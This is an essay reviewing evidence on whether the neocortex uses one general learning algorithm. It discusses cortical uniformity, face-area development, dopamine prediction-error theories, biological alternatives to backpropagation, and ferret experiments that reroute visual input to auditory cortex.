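The American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle gave the idea its best-known form in 1978, when he proposed that local circuits work in a qualitatively similar way in every region of the neocortex. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes his central claim, that the motor cortex has "nothing intrinsically motor" about it and that the same is true of the sensory cortex and sensation. Two decades earlier, he had recorded from the touch area of the cortex in cats and monkeys and found that cells with similar properties lie in columns running from the surface down to the white matter.

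In his popular book *On Intelligence*, which Zhu quotes at length in *How uniform is the neocortex?* (2020), Jeff Hawkins summarised the argument that cortical areas that look alike probably do the same thing to whatever reaches them. The same layers, cell types and connections recur throughout the neocortex, and the differences between areas are often so slight that trained anatomists disagree about them. An area would then be visual or motor because of what it connects to. Hawkins called this common operation an "algorithm", whereas Mountcastle wrote only of a similar "processing function" and, in that passage, made no claim about a common learning rule.

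The anatomist Tom Powell and his colleagues counted the neurons in a narrow block of tissue running through the full depth of the cortex. The number was nearly the same across areas in mice, rats, cats, monkeys and humans, although the cortex varied threefold in thickness. The one exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, which had about 50% more neurons. Douglas and Martin call these counts controversial, but they also report that, across areas and species, about 80% of cortical neurons excite the cells they connect to and about 20% inhibit them.

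Douglas and Martin also describe a "canonical" circuit, which they worked out from recordings and models of the cat's visual cortex. Signals from the eyes reach the cortex through the thalamus, but the thalamus supplies only about 5% of the excitatory synapses in the layer where most of its fibres end. Most of the others come from nearby cortical cells. In the canonical circuit, the thalamus provides just enough excitation to start some cells firing, and these cells amplify the signal by exciting one another. Inhibitory cells are part of the same loops. Douglas and Martin expect a scientist who understands this circuit in one area to understand it in the others. They contrast their view with the "Swiss army knife" picture from evolutionary psychology, in which each module has its own circuitry.

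Their best evidence that the circuit is general comes from a simulation. Heinzle and colleagues took the circuit measured in the cat's visual cortex and, with few modifications, made it perform the operations of the monkey's frontal eye fields, an area at the front of the brain. This shows that one circuit could do both jobs, but the monkey's own circuit may be different. Douglas and Martin admitted in 2007 that nobody had a complete picture of the connections in even one cortical area. When researchers tried to account for every synapse in the cat's primary visual cortex, they could not identify the source of 90% of the synapses in the top layer. Columns are also hard to delimit, because cells' branches spread well beyond any boundary an anatomist might draw.

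### From one circuit to many skills

If the circuit is the same everywhere in the cortex, something else must explain why adults use different parts of it to see, speak, plan and move. Byrnes thinks learning is the only plausible explanation. Areas with the same learning rule will learn to do different jobs if they receive different inputs and teaching signals. He compares this with the transformer, an artificial network design that engineers have trained to produce text, images, music and robot commands.

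*Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014) describes the "liquid state machine", a model in which even less is built in. A randomly wired network turns its input into many different signals, and training adjusts only the final connections that read those signals out. The same random network can therefore perform several tasks at once, each with its own trained readout.

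Uniform anatomy does not show that cortical areas come to differ through learning, however. Two areas can look the same under a microscope and still differ in the strengths of their synapses, where innate knowledge could be stored. The digit network that Shuvaev and colleagues generated from a compressed genome worked well before any training, while one with random connections performed at chance. An anatomist who could see only the layout of neurons and layers could not have told the two apart. Marcus and colleagues suggest that, similarly, cell shapes and layers in the cortex could follow a common template while molecular cues specific to each area guide the "last mile" of wiring.

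Zhu considers a related alternative, in which cortical areas resemble stem cells. They all start out alike, each with several genetically programmed responses available, and the kind of input an area receives triggers one of them. Visual input, for example, would trigger a program for vision. Zhu once thought this the most likely account, because recognising images, producing speech and judging a position in the board game Go seemed to require different and perhaps very complex methods. Then a single general method, training large networks on large amounts of data, succeeded at all three. Zhu reasons that if general learning algorithms exist at all, it is simpler to suppose that the cortex runs one. The method's success answers the objection that no single algorithm could do so many things. It is weaker evidence about the cortex, and Zhu accepts that its force depends on how closely artificial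 networks resemble human intuition.

### How much the areas differ

Marcus and colleagues think that the cortex contains many distinct building blocks, comparable to the basic instructions of a computer processor. Sensory areas might specialise in recognising patterns, the prefrontal cortex in holding information in mind, and motor areas in sequencing movements. Another proposed building block is variable binding, which means temporarily tying an item to a role, as when a listener takes "dog" to be the subject of a sentence. They call their list a preliminary guess, and it assigns some operations, such as adjusting a signal's strength, to many areas. The evidence they collected for physical differences between areas is firmer.

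| Feature | Sensory areas | Frontal and motor areas |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibitory cells | About 75% in primary visual cortex contain the protein parvalbumin | In prefrontal cortex the commonest type, about 45%, contains calretinin instead |
| Spines, the small outgrowths on which excitatory synapses form | Relatively few on cells in primary visual cortex | Up to 23 times as many on cells in prefrontal cortex |
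| Excitatory synapses used repeatedly in quick succession | Most weaken briefly | Some in frontal cortex grow briefly stronger |
| Prominent local connections | From layer 4 up to layers 2 and 3 | From layer 2 down to layer 5 in motor cortex |

Gene activity also varies across the human cortex, and it is more similar in regions that are closer together. One review that Marcus and colleagues cite lists 65 genes that are especially active in particular regions. A map of the human cortex by Glasser and colleagues (2016), which Byrnes cites, distinguishes 180 areas.

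Byrnes accepts these differences but interprets them as variations of one algorithm, much as engineers routinely give parts of an artificial network different sizes, learning speeds and training goals without changing the learning method. He also points out that the six-layered neocortex merges gradually into older, three-layered cortex. Two unrelated computer programs could not be blended like that because the intermediate versions would not work, whereas a network whose layers gradually shrink still learns at every stage. The argument is suggestive, but it assumes that a gradual change in anatomy reflects a gradual change in what the tissue computes.

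A difference of degree in the wiring may sometimes produce a new kind of operation. If cells excite one another strongly enough, a circuit can keep firing after its input has stopped, and so hold a memory. Marcus and colleagues think that the unusual synapses of the frontal cortex may contribute to this persistent activity. An engineer could equally well call the result a new setting or a new building block, so the dispute in such cases is largely about words.

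In other cases an experiment could separate the two readings. Researchers could impose the same patterns of activity on connected cells in visual, motor and prefrontal cortex, and measure how each synapse changes. If one equation described all three areas after a few constants were adjusted, the areas would differ only in the settings of a shared rule. Marcus and colleagues give an example in which the rules themselves would differ. Cells with one molecular label might form synapses only with partners that carry a matching label, while cells with another label might strengthen whichever synapses are active at the same time. Adjusting constants would not turn one rule into the other. Complete wiring diagrams of several areas would also help show whether the simulated move from cat vision to monkey eye fields corresponds to anything in real tissue.

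### Why both sides expect a face area

In most adults, one patch on the underside of the brain responds more strongly to faces than to other objects, and neighbouring patches respond more strongly to places, bodies or written words. These patches lie in roughly the same positions across people. On a modular view, the face area evolved because faces matter in social life, and genes put it in the same place in everyone.

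Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, explain the same regularity without an innate face area. The visual cortex contains many retinotopic maps, in which neighbouring points in the scene activate neighbouring points in the cortex. Each cell responds to only a small window on the scene, and these windows are smallest near the centre of gaze. Many cells respond best to a line that ends within their window. These cells respond more to a tight curve than to a long straight line, so the central part of the map favours small, curved shapes, and the part that represents the edges of the view favours large, straight ones. Babies look directly at faces, while walls and furniture fill the rest of the view, so experience tunes the central part to faces and the outer part to scenes. The face area ends up in the same place because everyone inherits much the same map and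 nearly everyone sees faces.

Literate adults have a reading area in a consistent position, although writing is too recent for evolution to have built one. Adults who played the video game Pokémon extensively as children also have patches of cortex that respond to its characters. A consistent location therefore does not prove that an area evolved for its present function. But a modular theorist can reply that reading borrows tissue that evolved for something else, and that faces are different because they have mattered for millions of years. Evidence from adult brains cannot settle this, because the two accounts differ on what happens in an animal that grows up without seeing faces, and on whether the map or the face area develops first.

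### Maps in newborn monkeys

Arcaro and Livingstone (2017), in *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, examined the order of events by scanning two macaque monkeys at 10 and 18 days old. Film clips of faces and scenes produced almost no detectable response in the cortex, so the researchers measured spontaneous activity while the screen was blank. Two places whose activity rises and falls together are probably connected, directly or through other areas.

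The researchers compared the left and right halves of the brain because blurring of the signal alone can make nearby places in the same half seem correlated. For all 16 visual areas they tested, an area's activity best matched that of its counterpart on the other side. The match was weaker with the counterpart's neighbours and weaker still with more distant areas. The areas also fell into the two broad pathways found in adult monkeys, one running towards the top of the brain and the other towards the temporal lobe.

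To look for maps within the areas, they divided the central 10 degrees of the map in primary visual cortex into eight bands by distance from the centre of gaze. They then found which band each point in the other visual areas matched best. When the monkeys were over 18 months old and could hold their gaze still, the researchers mapped the same areas with visual stimuli, the usual method. The newborn estimates differed from these later maps by an average of only 2.2 degrees.

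Face patches, by contrast, did not appear in these monkeys until they were about 200 days old. At 10 and 18 days, the spot that later became a face patch was most closely linked to the centre of gaze, as the map account predicts. A scanner may miss the earliest stages, since electrodes have detected individual cells that respond more to faces than to other images in macaques five and a half weeks old, according to Arcaro and Livingstone's later review. Two animals are also a small sample, and both had been able to see for more than a week. Still, it would be surprising if monkeys had acquired orderly maps across the whole visual system in that time while their cortex barely responded to pictures.

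These maps are compatible with learning from scratch, because Byrnes's use of the term allows a learner to inherit its large-scale wiring, as a convolutional network does. The findings are stronger evidence against an innate face area in the cortex, but they don't rule one out, because an evolved area could mature late.

The brain's structure at birth depends on neural activity as well as genes. Chemical gradients lay down a rough map, which is then refined by waves of spontaneous activity in the retina that begin before the eyes have seen anything. Neighbouring retinal cells fire together during a wave, so a rule that strengthens synapses between cells active at the same time can sharpen the map, in effect using the waves as training data.

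### Firing sequences in tissue without senses

Brain organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. They have never been connected to eyes, ears or a body, so any order in their activity must have arisen without sensory experience. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues (2025) placed slices of human organoids on a chip with 26,400 recording sites, of which 1,024 could record at once. The cells fired in bursts lasting a few hundred milliseconds, separated by quieter periods of up to several seconds.

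Within these bursts, some cells fired in a consistent order. The researchers called cells that fired at least twice in every burst "backbone" cells. These made up an average of 28% of the cells in eight organoids, though the share varied widely, and their timing stayed stable over hours of recording. The sequences disappeared when the researchers shuffled the recorded signals while preserving each cell's average firing rate and the overall rhythm of the bursts. In the living tissue, drugs that block excitatory synapses stopped both the bursts and the sequences.

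Mouse organoids and slices of cortex from newborn mice also produced sequences. Flat cultures of real cortical neurons, which the researchers had separated and allowed to reconnect in a dish, did not. Neurons alone are therefore not enough, and the sequences seem to depend on how tissue assembles itself in three dimensions. In the published version, van der Molen and colleagues conclude that a "preconfigured architecture" constrains the sequences.

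The headline of UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), makes the bolder claim that the instructions are "for understanding the world". The experiment provides no evidence of that. An organoid has nothing to perceive and no behaviour to control, so the recordings cannot show whether a firing sequence represents anything or would be useful to an animal. Work on the hippocampus suggests a more modest role. Rodents appear to record new experiences using firing sequences that already existed, a phenomenon called preplay, and young mice produce such sequences before they have explored much. The sequences could provide an order for later experiences without containing any information about them. Such an innate structure for learning would fit both Zador's account of the rat's sense of place and a cortex that learns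 from scratch.

### Random wiring and the need to learn

Byrnes also argues that some regions could not hold useful innate knowledge even if evolution favoured it. His argument concerns tiny neurons called granule cells, most of which are in the cerebellum, though he also counts cells in the hippocampus and in layer 4 of many areas of the neocortex. He thinks they perform "pattern separation", which means combining incoming signals in a very large number of ways. Most of the combinations are useless, but with enough of them a few will happen to be informative, and the next stage can learn to rely on those. The advantage of this arrangement is that real neurons can adjust a single layer of synapses much more easily than they can coordinate changes across several layers.

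Byrnes believes that each granule cell connects to a random selection of the signals nearby. If so, a given granule cell would carry a different combination of signals in each person, and genes could not specify which granule cells the next stage should rely on. The next stage would have to learn this, however strongly natural selection might favour innate skill.

Byrnes gives three reasons for thinking the wiring is random. First, random mixing works well mathematically, because different inputs then tend to activate groups of cells that overlap very little. Second, it would be hard for the genome to specify individual connections for the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells. Third, genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of their Kenyon cells, which seem to do a similar job in insects. He is unsure what experiments show in vertebrates.

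The argument holds for knowledge that depends on particular combinations, but it does not rule out all innate knowledge. The wiring is random only locally, so genes could still determine that one patch of granule cells receives touch signals and another receives balance signals. A cell that pooled the output of a whole patch could respond usefully to touch without learning, because the random details would average out. The argument is also less secure for the neocortex than for the cerebellum. Motor cortex has no distinct layer 4, and layer 4 cells in the cat's visual cortex respond selectively to lines at particular angles, which is more order than expected from random mixing, although activity could have sorted those connections after a random start. To find out, researchers would have to compare layer 4 wiring in genetically identical mammals before their eyes open, much as others have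 compared the wiring of Kenyon cells in flies.

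## Recordings of learning signals in the brain

A learning algorithm in the brain is a rule for changing the connections between cells. Anatomy can show which cells connect, but to find the rule, researchers have to record from the brain while it learns. They have made the most progress with dopamine. A small group of cells in the midbrain, the top part of the brainstem, releases this chemical in the striatum and frontal cortex. Rats will press a bar to stimulate the pathways of these cells, often choosing this over food or sex. When a drug blocks dopamine's effects, animals take longer to learn to press a bar for food.

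### Reward prediction error

The leading theory of what dopamine cells signal comes from temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that engineers also use to train machines. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought it into psychology in the early 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of how much future reward it can expect in each state, such as "the light is on". Whenever it moves from a state s to a new state s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates

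δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than the learner expected. The learner multiplies δ by a learning rate and adds the product to V(s).

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. Let the learning rate be 0.1 and, for simplicity, let γ be 1. V(light) starts at 0, so on the first trial the surprise at the juice is 1 and V(light) rises to 0.1. On the second trial the surprise is 0.9, and V(light) rises to 0.19. After n trials the surprise has shrunk to 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.12 after 20 trials. Because the light is still unpredictable, its appearance then raises the expected reward from 0 to about 0.88, so δ at that moment is 0.88. If the juice then fails to arrive, δ is 0 −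 0.88, or −0.88.

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) matched this pattern to recordings from monkeys that had to touch a lever when a small light appeared. Before training, most dopamine cells fired a short burst just after the monkey received juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells' firing dropped below its usual rate exactly when the juice would have come. The theory also explains an effect called blocking. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the food is no longer a surprise.

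The cells responded in the same way to juice and to a piece of apple, as we would expect if the signal can train many kinds of behaviour. However, the model needs a way to keep time in order to predict when the drop in firing occurs. Schultz and colleagues assumed that a cue sets off a series of internal signals, one for each moment after it, each with its own adjustable weight. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain might do this.

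Later recordings from mice showed that dopamine cells do not all signal the same error. A medium-sized reward made some cells fire more than usual and others less, as if each cell compared it with a different prediction. An algorithm from AI research explains how this could happen. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 1 or 0. A learner that gives good and bad surprises equal weight settles on an estimate, V, of 0.5. An optimistic learner that gives good surprises three times the weight settles where 3(1 − V) = V, which is 0.75, and a pessimistic learner with the opposite bias settles at 0.25. Together, such cells can represent the whole range of likely rewards, not just the average. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar mix of optimistic and pessimistic neurons in the frontal cortex of primates. This refines temporal-difference learning, since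 each cell still signals the difference between what happened and what was predicted.

### A rival account based on causes

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that dopamine signals that an event is worth finding the cause of, rather than reporting prediction errors. In their model, when a reward arrives, the animal learns by checking its memory for cues that came before the reward more often than chance would predict. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn what it finds into a forecast of reward. This theory and the prediction-error theory usually predict the same thing, because cues that regularly precede rewards also tend to be followed by them. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests in which the predictions differ.

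In the first test, mice with no experience of laboratory tasks received drops of sugar water at random, on average every 12 seconds. Their dopamine response to the sugar rose over time in every animal. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the response should have been greatest at the start and then fallen slightly as the mice came to expect sugar in that place. The mice licked up the sugar eagerly from the first drop, so they did not need time to learn that they liked it. Another test used a tone that the mice already associated with sugar three seconds later. When the researchers lengthened the wait to nine seconds, the mice soon changed the timing of their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone stayed much the same. Temporal-difference learning predicts a weaker response, because it discounts later rewards.

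A later experiment from the same laboratory challenges the fixed learning rate in the worked case above. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained two groups of mice to associate a tone with sugar. Mice that waited about 60 seconds between trials needed an average of 94 trials to learn, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed 9. Both groups took about the same total time, so nine in ten of the first group's trials apparently added nothing. A third group had 60-second waits but only six trials a day, and learned no faster per trial than the first. When sugar followed only half the tones, which doubled the time between rewards, mice learned after about half as many rewards. The same relationship between spacing and learning held when the tone predicted a shock.

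In the causal model, learning depends on the time between rewards because the animal updates its associations when a reward arrives. A temporal-difference model can produce the same result if its learning rate grows in proportion to that time, but Burke and colleagues object that the theory doesn't explain why the rate should grow this way.

Defenders of prediction error have found evidence for their account. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) describes mice that learned to expect a reward after a cue and then received extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, both licking and the dopamine response to the original cue declined. When a second cue announced them, neither changed. Temporal-difference learning can explain this if the model also assigns a value to the time between trials. Unannounced rewards raise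 that value, so the original cue adds less to the reward the mouse already expects. The causal model should have predicted a decline in both cases, because in both the original cue no longer precedes every reward.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. If so, every reward would still follow a familiar kind of cue, and the association would survive. Both sides can therefore explain results that don't fit by changing their assumptions about how a mouse divides up its experience, and the equation behind the dopamine signal remains unsettled. Settling it would do little to show whether learning is general, however, because neither algorithm contains any information about sugar or tones, and both could in principle learn about any cue the animal can detect.

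### Errors about actions and neutral events

Dopamine also carries signals that have little to do with reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to one side if a burst of tones was mostly low and to the other if it was mostly high. In the lower front part of the striatum, dopamine responded to rewards as the standard theory predicts. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to reward.

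The researchers concluded that the signal in the tail was an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how predictable that action was in that situation. If a mouse has gone left after nine out of ten high tones, going left again produces only a small error. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. A larger or smaller reward than usual did not significantly change it. When the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail as a mouse made its choice, the light had no immediate effect on the mouse's movements, but the mouse gradually became more likely to make the same choice after similar sounds. Mice did not seek out a place where they received the light, so the signal seems to strengthen habits without being pleasant.

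In a simulation, a learner with only this signal never mastered the task. It began by choosing sides at random and never improved, because it could only reinforce what it had already done. A learner with only reward prediction errors did master the task, and one with both signals learned faster. In the experiments with mice, switching off cells in the tail made little difference early in training, but the effect grew steadily once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time. Together, these results suggest that reward guides a behaviour at first, and the second system then stores it as a habit.

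In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025), rats learned that one neutral cue followed another before either was linked to reward. Dopamine tracked the rats' errors in predicting these cues as well as their later errors in predicting reward. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* reports that dopamine in another part of the striatum fits a partial error, which compares the reward with what the current stimulus predicts and ignores the animal's other reasons to expect reward. No single equation yet covers all these signals, but most of them compare an event with a prediction of it, and this kind of comparison could be used to learn about many subjects.

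### The credit assignment problem

A reward signal gives a large network very little guidance. If dopamine signals that an outcome was better than expected, that signal does not show whether a particular synapse in an early visual area helped or hindered. Working out how much each connection contributed to a result is called the credit assignment problem. It becomes harder as more layers of neurons separate a synapse from the behaviour it influences.

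Artificial networks solve the problem with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output. A chain of three artificial neurons is enough to show how. The first has activity x and excites the second through a connection of strength w₁, so the second has activity h = w₁x. The second excites the third through a connection of strength w₂, which gives an output y = w₂h. If the correct output is t, the error is e = t − y, and backpropagation changes the two connections by

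Δw₂ = αeh and Δw₁ = αew₂x

where α is the learning rate. The first formula uses only the error and the activity of the neuron that sends the signal. The second also needs w₂, the strength of a different connection further along the chain. With more layers, each change depends on the strengths of all the connections between that point and the output.

Real synapses pass signals in one direction, and no known mechanism transmits their strength back to earlier neurons. The brain could send errors back through a separate set of connections, but their strengths would need to match those of the forward connections, which is known as the weight transport problem. Neurons would also need a way to represent negative errors, since their firing rates cannot fall below zero, and to keep error signals separate from ordinary ones. The biologist Francis Crick raised doubts of this kind in 1989, and many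 neuroscientists still share them.

Timing is a further difficulty, even for methods that avoid weight transport. In the simulations of *On Biologically Plausible Learning in Continuous Time* (2025), a synapse changed correctly only if its input and the matching error signal overlapped in time. Reliable learning required a synapse to stay ready to change for ten to a hundred times as long as the stimulus lasted. Typical stimuli reach the cortex for tens of milliseconds, so the synapse would have to keep a trace of them for a few seconds.

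Theorists have proposed several ways the cortex could do something similar to backpropagation using signals available at each synapse. In predictive coding, each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below, and separate cells pass the prediction error back up. Each synapse can then adjust using the errors and activity of the cells it joins. *A neuronal least-action principle for real-time learning in cortical circuits* places the errors inside individual neurons, in the branches that reach towards the brain's surface. EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* describes a related theory of how cortical neurons could learn patterns that unfold over time, such as speech and music.

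In prospective configuration, which Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues described in 2024, a network first settles into the activity it should have had, and then its synapses change to make that activity more likely. This reverses the usual order. Their example is a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day it cannot hear the water because its ear is injured. Backpropagation would weaken connections that both expectations share, so the bear would also become less confident of finding salmon. With prospective configuration, the network first finds activity that fits both the silence and the smell of fish, which largely preserves what the bear knows about salmon.

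### O'Reilly's account of the neocortex

*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) makes the most ambitious recent claim to have found the cortical algorithm. O'Reilly thinks a satisfactory theory must meet three criteria. The algorithm must approximate a powerful general-purpose method that can scale to human-level intelligence. The known circuits of the neocortex and related structures must be able to run it. And the theory must explain in chemical detail how synapses carry it out. O'Reilly believes that only backpropagation meets the first criterion, and that only one theory of how the brain might approximate it meets the other two.

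In that theory, neurons do not need to send errors at all. The cortex first represents a prediction and then, a fraction of a second later, the outcome. Because cortical areas excite one another in both directions, any difference between the two spreads through the network and slightly raises or lowers the activity of neurons in other layers. Each synapse can detect this change locally:

ΔW = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻

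Here x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, minus signs mark the prediction phase, and plus signs mark the outcome phase. If the prediction was right, activity is the same in both phases, so the synapse doesn't change. O'Reilly showed in 1996 that changes of this kind closely approximate those backpropagation would make.

O'Reilly proposes that the two phases are produced by the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with many areas of the cortex. Many ordinary connections from layer 6 of higher cortical areas supply the pulvinar with the prediction. A few unusually strong connections come from layer 5 of lower areas, where the cells fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds. During a burst, these connections impose the outcome on the pulvinar. The pulvinar sends the prediction and then the outcome back to the cortex, and the full cycle takes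 about a fifth of a second.

O'Reilly prefers this arrangement to predictive coding because predictive coding requires separate populations of cells for predictions, outcomes and errors. There is little evidence that the cortex has such populations. In the standard version of predictive coding, only errors travel upwards, but recordings show that higher areas represent what an animal is looking at even when it is not surprising. Supporters of predictive coding cite the fact that neurons respond less to events an animal expects, but this could also happen because cells respond less after they have been active for a while.

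The main new evidence comes from *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (Jang, Flores and colleagues, 2026). O'Reilly also worked on the experiment. In slices of mouse hippocampus, the researchers stimulated the fibres leading to a neuron at 25 or 50 pulses a second and injected a correspondingly weak or strong current into the neuron. Each pattern lasted 200 milliseconds, and the level of stimulation could change halfway through. After ten repetitions, the researchers measured how strongly the neuron responded to a test pulse.

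The table compares the results to two predictions, with low activity counted as 1 and high activity as 2. The second prediction comes from the simplest form of Hebbian learning, in which a synapse grows stronger the more the two cells it connects are active together.

| Activity in the first and second halves | Change predicted by O'Reilly's rule | Joint activity on a simple Hebbian count | Response 30–35 minutes later (1 = no change) |
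|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 4 − 1 = +3 | 5 | 1.42 ± 0.15 |
| High, then low | 1 − 4 = −3 | 5 | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| Low throughout | 0 | 2 | 1.12 ± 0.15 |
| High throughout | 0 | 8 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |

The first two patterns contain the same total activity but had opposite effects, which a simple Hebbian rule cannot explain. Under such a rule, the pattern with the most activity should also have strengthened the synapse most, but it produced no clear change. The evidence for a difference between rising and constant activity is weaker than the averages suggest, because they differ by less than two standard errors, with only 11 or 12 cells in each of these groups.

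The experiment also leaves most of the theory untested. The slices came from the hippocampus of mice 16 to 18 days old, but the theory is about the neocortex. Electrodes imposed the activity, so the slices were not predicting anything. The result also cannot show that errors spread through several layers of a living cortex or that the pulvinar supplies the two phases. Jang and colleagues suggest that the synapse compares a fast and a slow chemical response to calcium, involving two competing enzymes, but say the molecular basis is "yet to be determined". O'Reilly's third criterion therefore remains unmet in an important respect.

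The first criterion matters more for the wider dispute. O'Reilly requires any theory of cortical learning to include a powerful general-purpose algorithm, and cites the success of backpropagation in machines as support. Someone who thinks the cortex consists of specialised mechanisms would reject that requirement. O'Reilly's paper is thus an argument about which general algorithm the cortex runs, and gives little independent reason to think that it runs one. Applying the same four patterns to slices from several cortical areas would be one way to test whether those areas share a learning rule.

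### Several rules in one neuron

Even a single neuron may use more than one learning rule. In the same part of the hippocampus that Jang and colleagues studied, a long burst of excitation in a neuron's outer branches can quickly strengthen synapses that were active up to several seconds earlier. Researchers have recently found a similar process in layer 5 of the neocortex. O'Reilly thinks the two kinds of learning work together, with slow learning building a detailed model of the world and fast learning adjusting the cells that carry the cortex's output so that the animal can use that model for whatever it needs to do at the moment. The fast changes in the hippocampus often fade, which would stop them from overwriting what the slow process has learned.

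In 2025, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama found another combination of learning rules, this time in living mice. They watched individual synapses in the motor cortex while the mice learned a movement. Synapses on the branches near the base of a neuron tended to grow stronger if they were active when the neuron fired. Synapses on the upper branches, which reach towards the surface of the brain, tended to grow stronger if neighbouring synapses were active at the same time. Preventing the neurons from firing reduced the strengthening near the base but did not affect the upper branches, so the two rules are separate.

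The cortex can still be uniform if a single cell uses several learning rules, provided that every area has the same set. Having several rules may even make a general learner possible, much as the simulated mouse did better with two kinds of prediction error than with one. But it also makes it unlikely that a single short equation will describe all learning in the cortex, let alone in the whole brain.

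In 2016, Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed three hypotheses about how general and specialised elements might fit together. The first was that the brain, like an artificial network, learns by reducing cost functions, which measure how badly it is doing at something. The second was that these cost functions differ between brain areas and change as a child develops, and the third was that learning happens within specialised structures suited to particular problems. On this view, the whole cortex could use one powerful learning method, and evolution could still influence what each area learns by giving it a particular goal at a particular age. Dopamine signals differ between parts of the striatum, which fits the second hypothesis well.

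Evolution likewise determines what counts as the reward r in the temporal-difference algorithm. The mice that licked up sugar from the first drop, for example, had not learned to like it. The algorithm can also learn only about the cues it receives. Suppose one animal can connect any cue with any outcome, while another's innate wiring lets it connect only certain pairs. If an experimenter trains both on a pair that both can learn, their dopamine cells could behave identically. To tell the animals apart, the experimenter would have to test pairs that one of them might fail to learn, such as a sound and an upset stomach, which rats connect far less readily than they connect a taste with one.

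## Animal experiments that reroute senses, restrict upbringing or test what can be conditioned

Recordings show what a circuit has learned, but not what else it could have learned. To test this, experimenters have rerouted sensory signals to parts of the brain that do not normally receive them, raised animals without some common experience, and tried to teach animals to connect events that rarely go together in nature.

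### Sending sight to the auditory cortex

Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through different parts of the thalamus. In newborn ferrets, the fibres from the thalamus have not yet grown into the cortex, so a surgeon can change what an area of cortex will receive before it has received anything. Mriganka Sur, Preston Garraghty and Anna Roe did this in *Experimentally induced visual projections into auditory thalamus and cortex* (1988).

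*Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* traces the method back to work on hamsters. The surgeon destroys the upper layers of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where many fibres from the eyes end, and cuts the pathway that carries signals from the ears to the auditory thalamus. Fibres from the eyes then grow into the auditory thalamus, which has lost its usual input and now passes visual signals along its normal route to the auditory cortex. The surgeon does not touch the cortex or its connections with the thalamus. Douglas Frost used a similar operation in hamsters to send visual signals to the part of the thalamus that processes touch.

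The auditory cortex normally contains a map of sound frequency, which has one dimension because the inner ear arranges sounds from low to high. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* reports that in the rewired ferrets, the auditory cortex instead contained an orderly map of the retina, which is a two-dimensional surface. The layout depended partly on the existing connections of the auditory pathway and partly on patterns of activity arriving from the eyes.

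Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, tested whether rewired auditory cortex develops the fine structure of visual cortex. In the visual cortex, cells that prefer lines at the same angle cluster together, and the clusters for different angles meet at points called pinwheel centres. The researchers operated on ferrets one day after birth to route visual signals to the auditory cortex, let them grow up, and showed them moving stripes at various angles. They tracked where cells were active by measuring small changes in the light reflected from the surface of the cortex. The stripes produced no detectable response in the auditory cortex of normal ferrets, but in the rewired ferrets they revealed both clusters and pinwheels.

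Cells in the rewired cortex were as selective for angle as cells in a normal visual cortex, but Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization". It had 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in the visual cortex, and its clusters were larger and less regularly spaced. The connections between distant cells had also changed. A tracer injected at one spot labelled an average of 12 patches of connected cells in both the visual cortex and the rewired auditory cortex, but 4 in normal auditory cortex. The rewired patches were larger and less regular than those in the visual cortex.

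In the same year, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested what ferrets could do with such a cortex. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, they rewired only one side of the brain. Each side receives signals from the opposite half of the visual scene, so they could show a light to either the normal side or the rewired side. They trained the ferrets to go left for a light shown to the normal side and right for a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side. If the ferrets had perceived it as a sound, they should have gone right, but they went left.

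To check whether the ferrets were using some remaining part of the ordinary visual pathway, the researchers destroyed the visual thalamus on the rewired side, which made no significant difference. But destroying the rewired auditory cortex severely reduced the ferrets' ability to detect the light and left their response to sound intact. Makin and Krakauer (2023), whose review *Against cortical reorganisation* is sceptical of most claims of this kind, accept this as powerful evidence that the rewired area guided visual behaviour.

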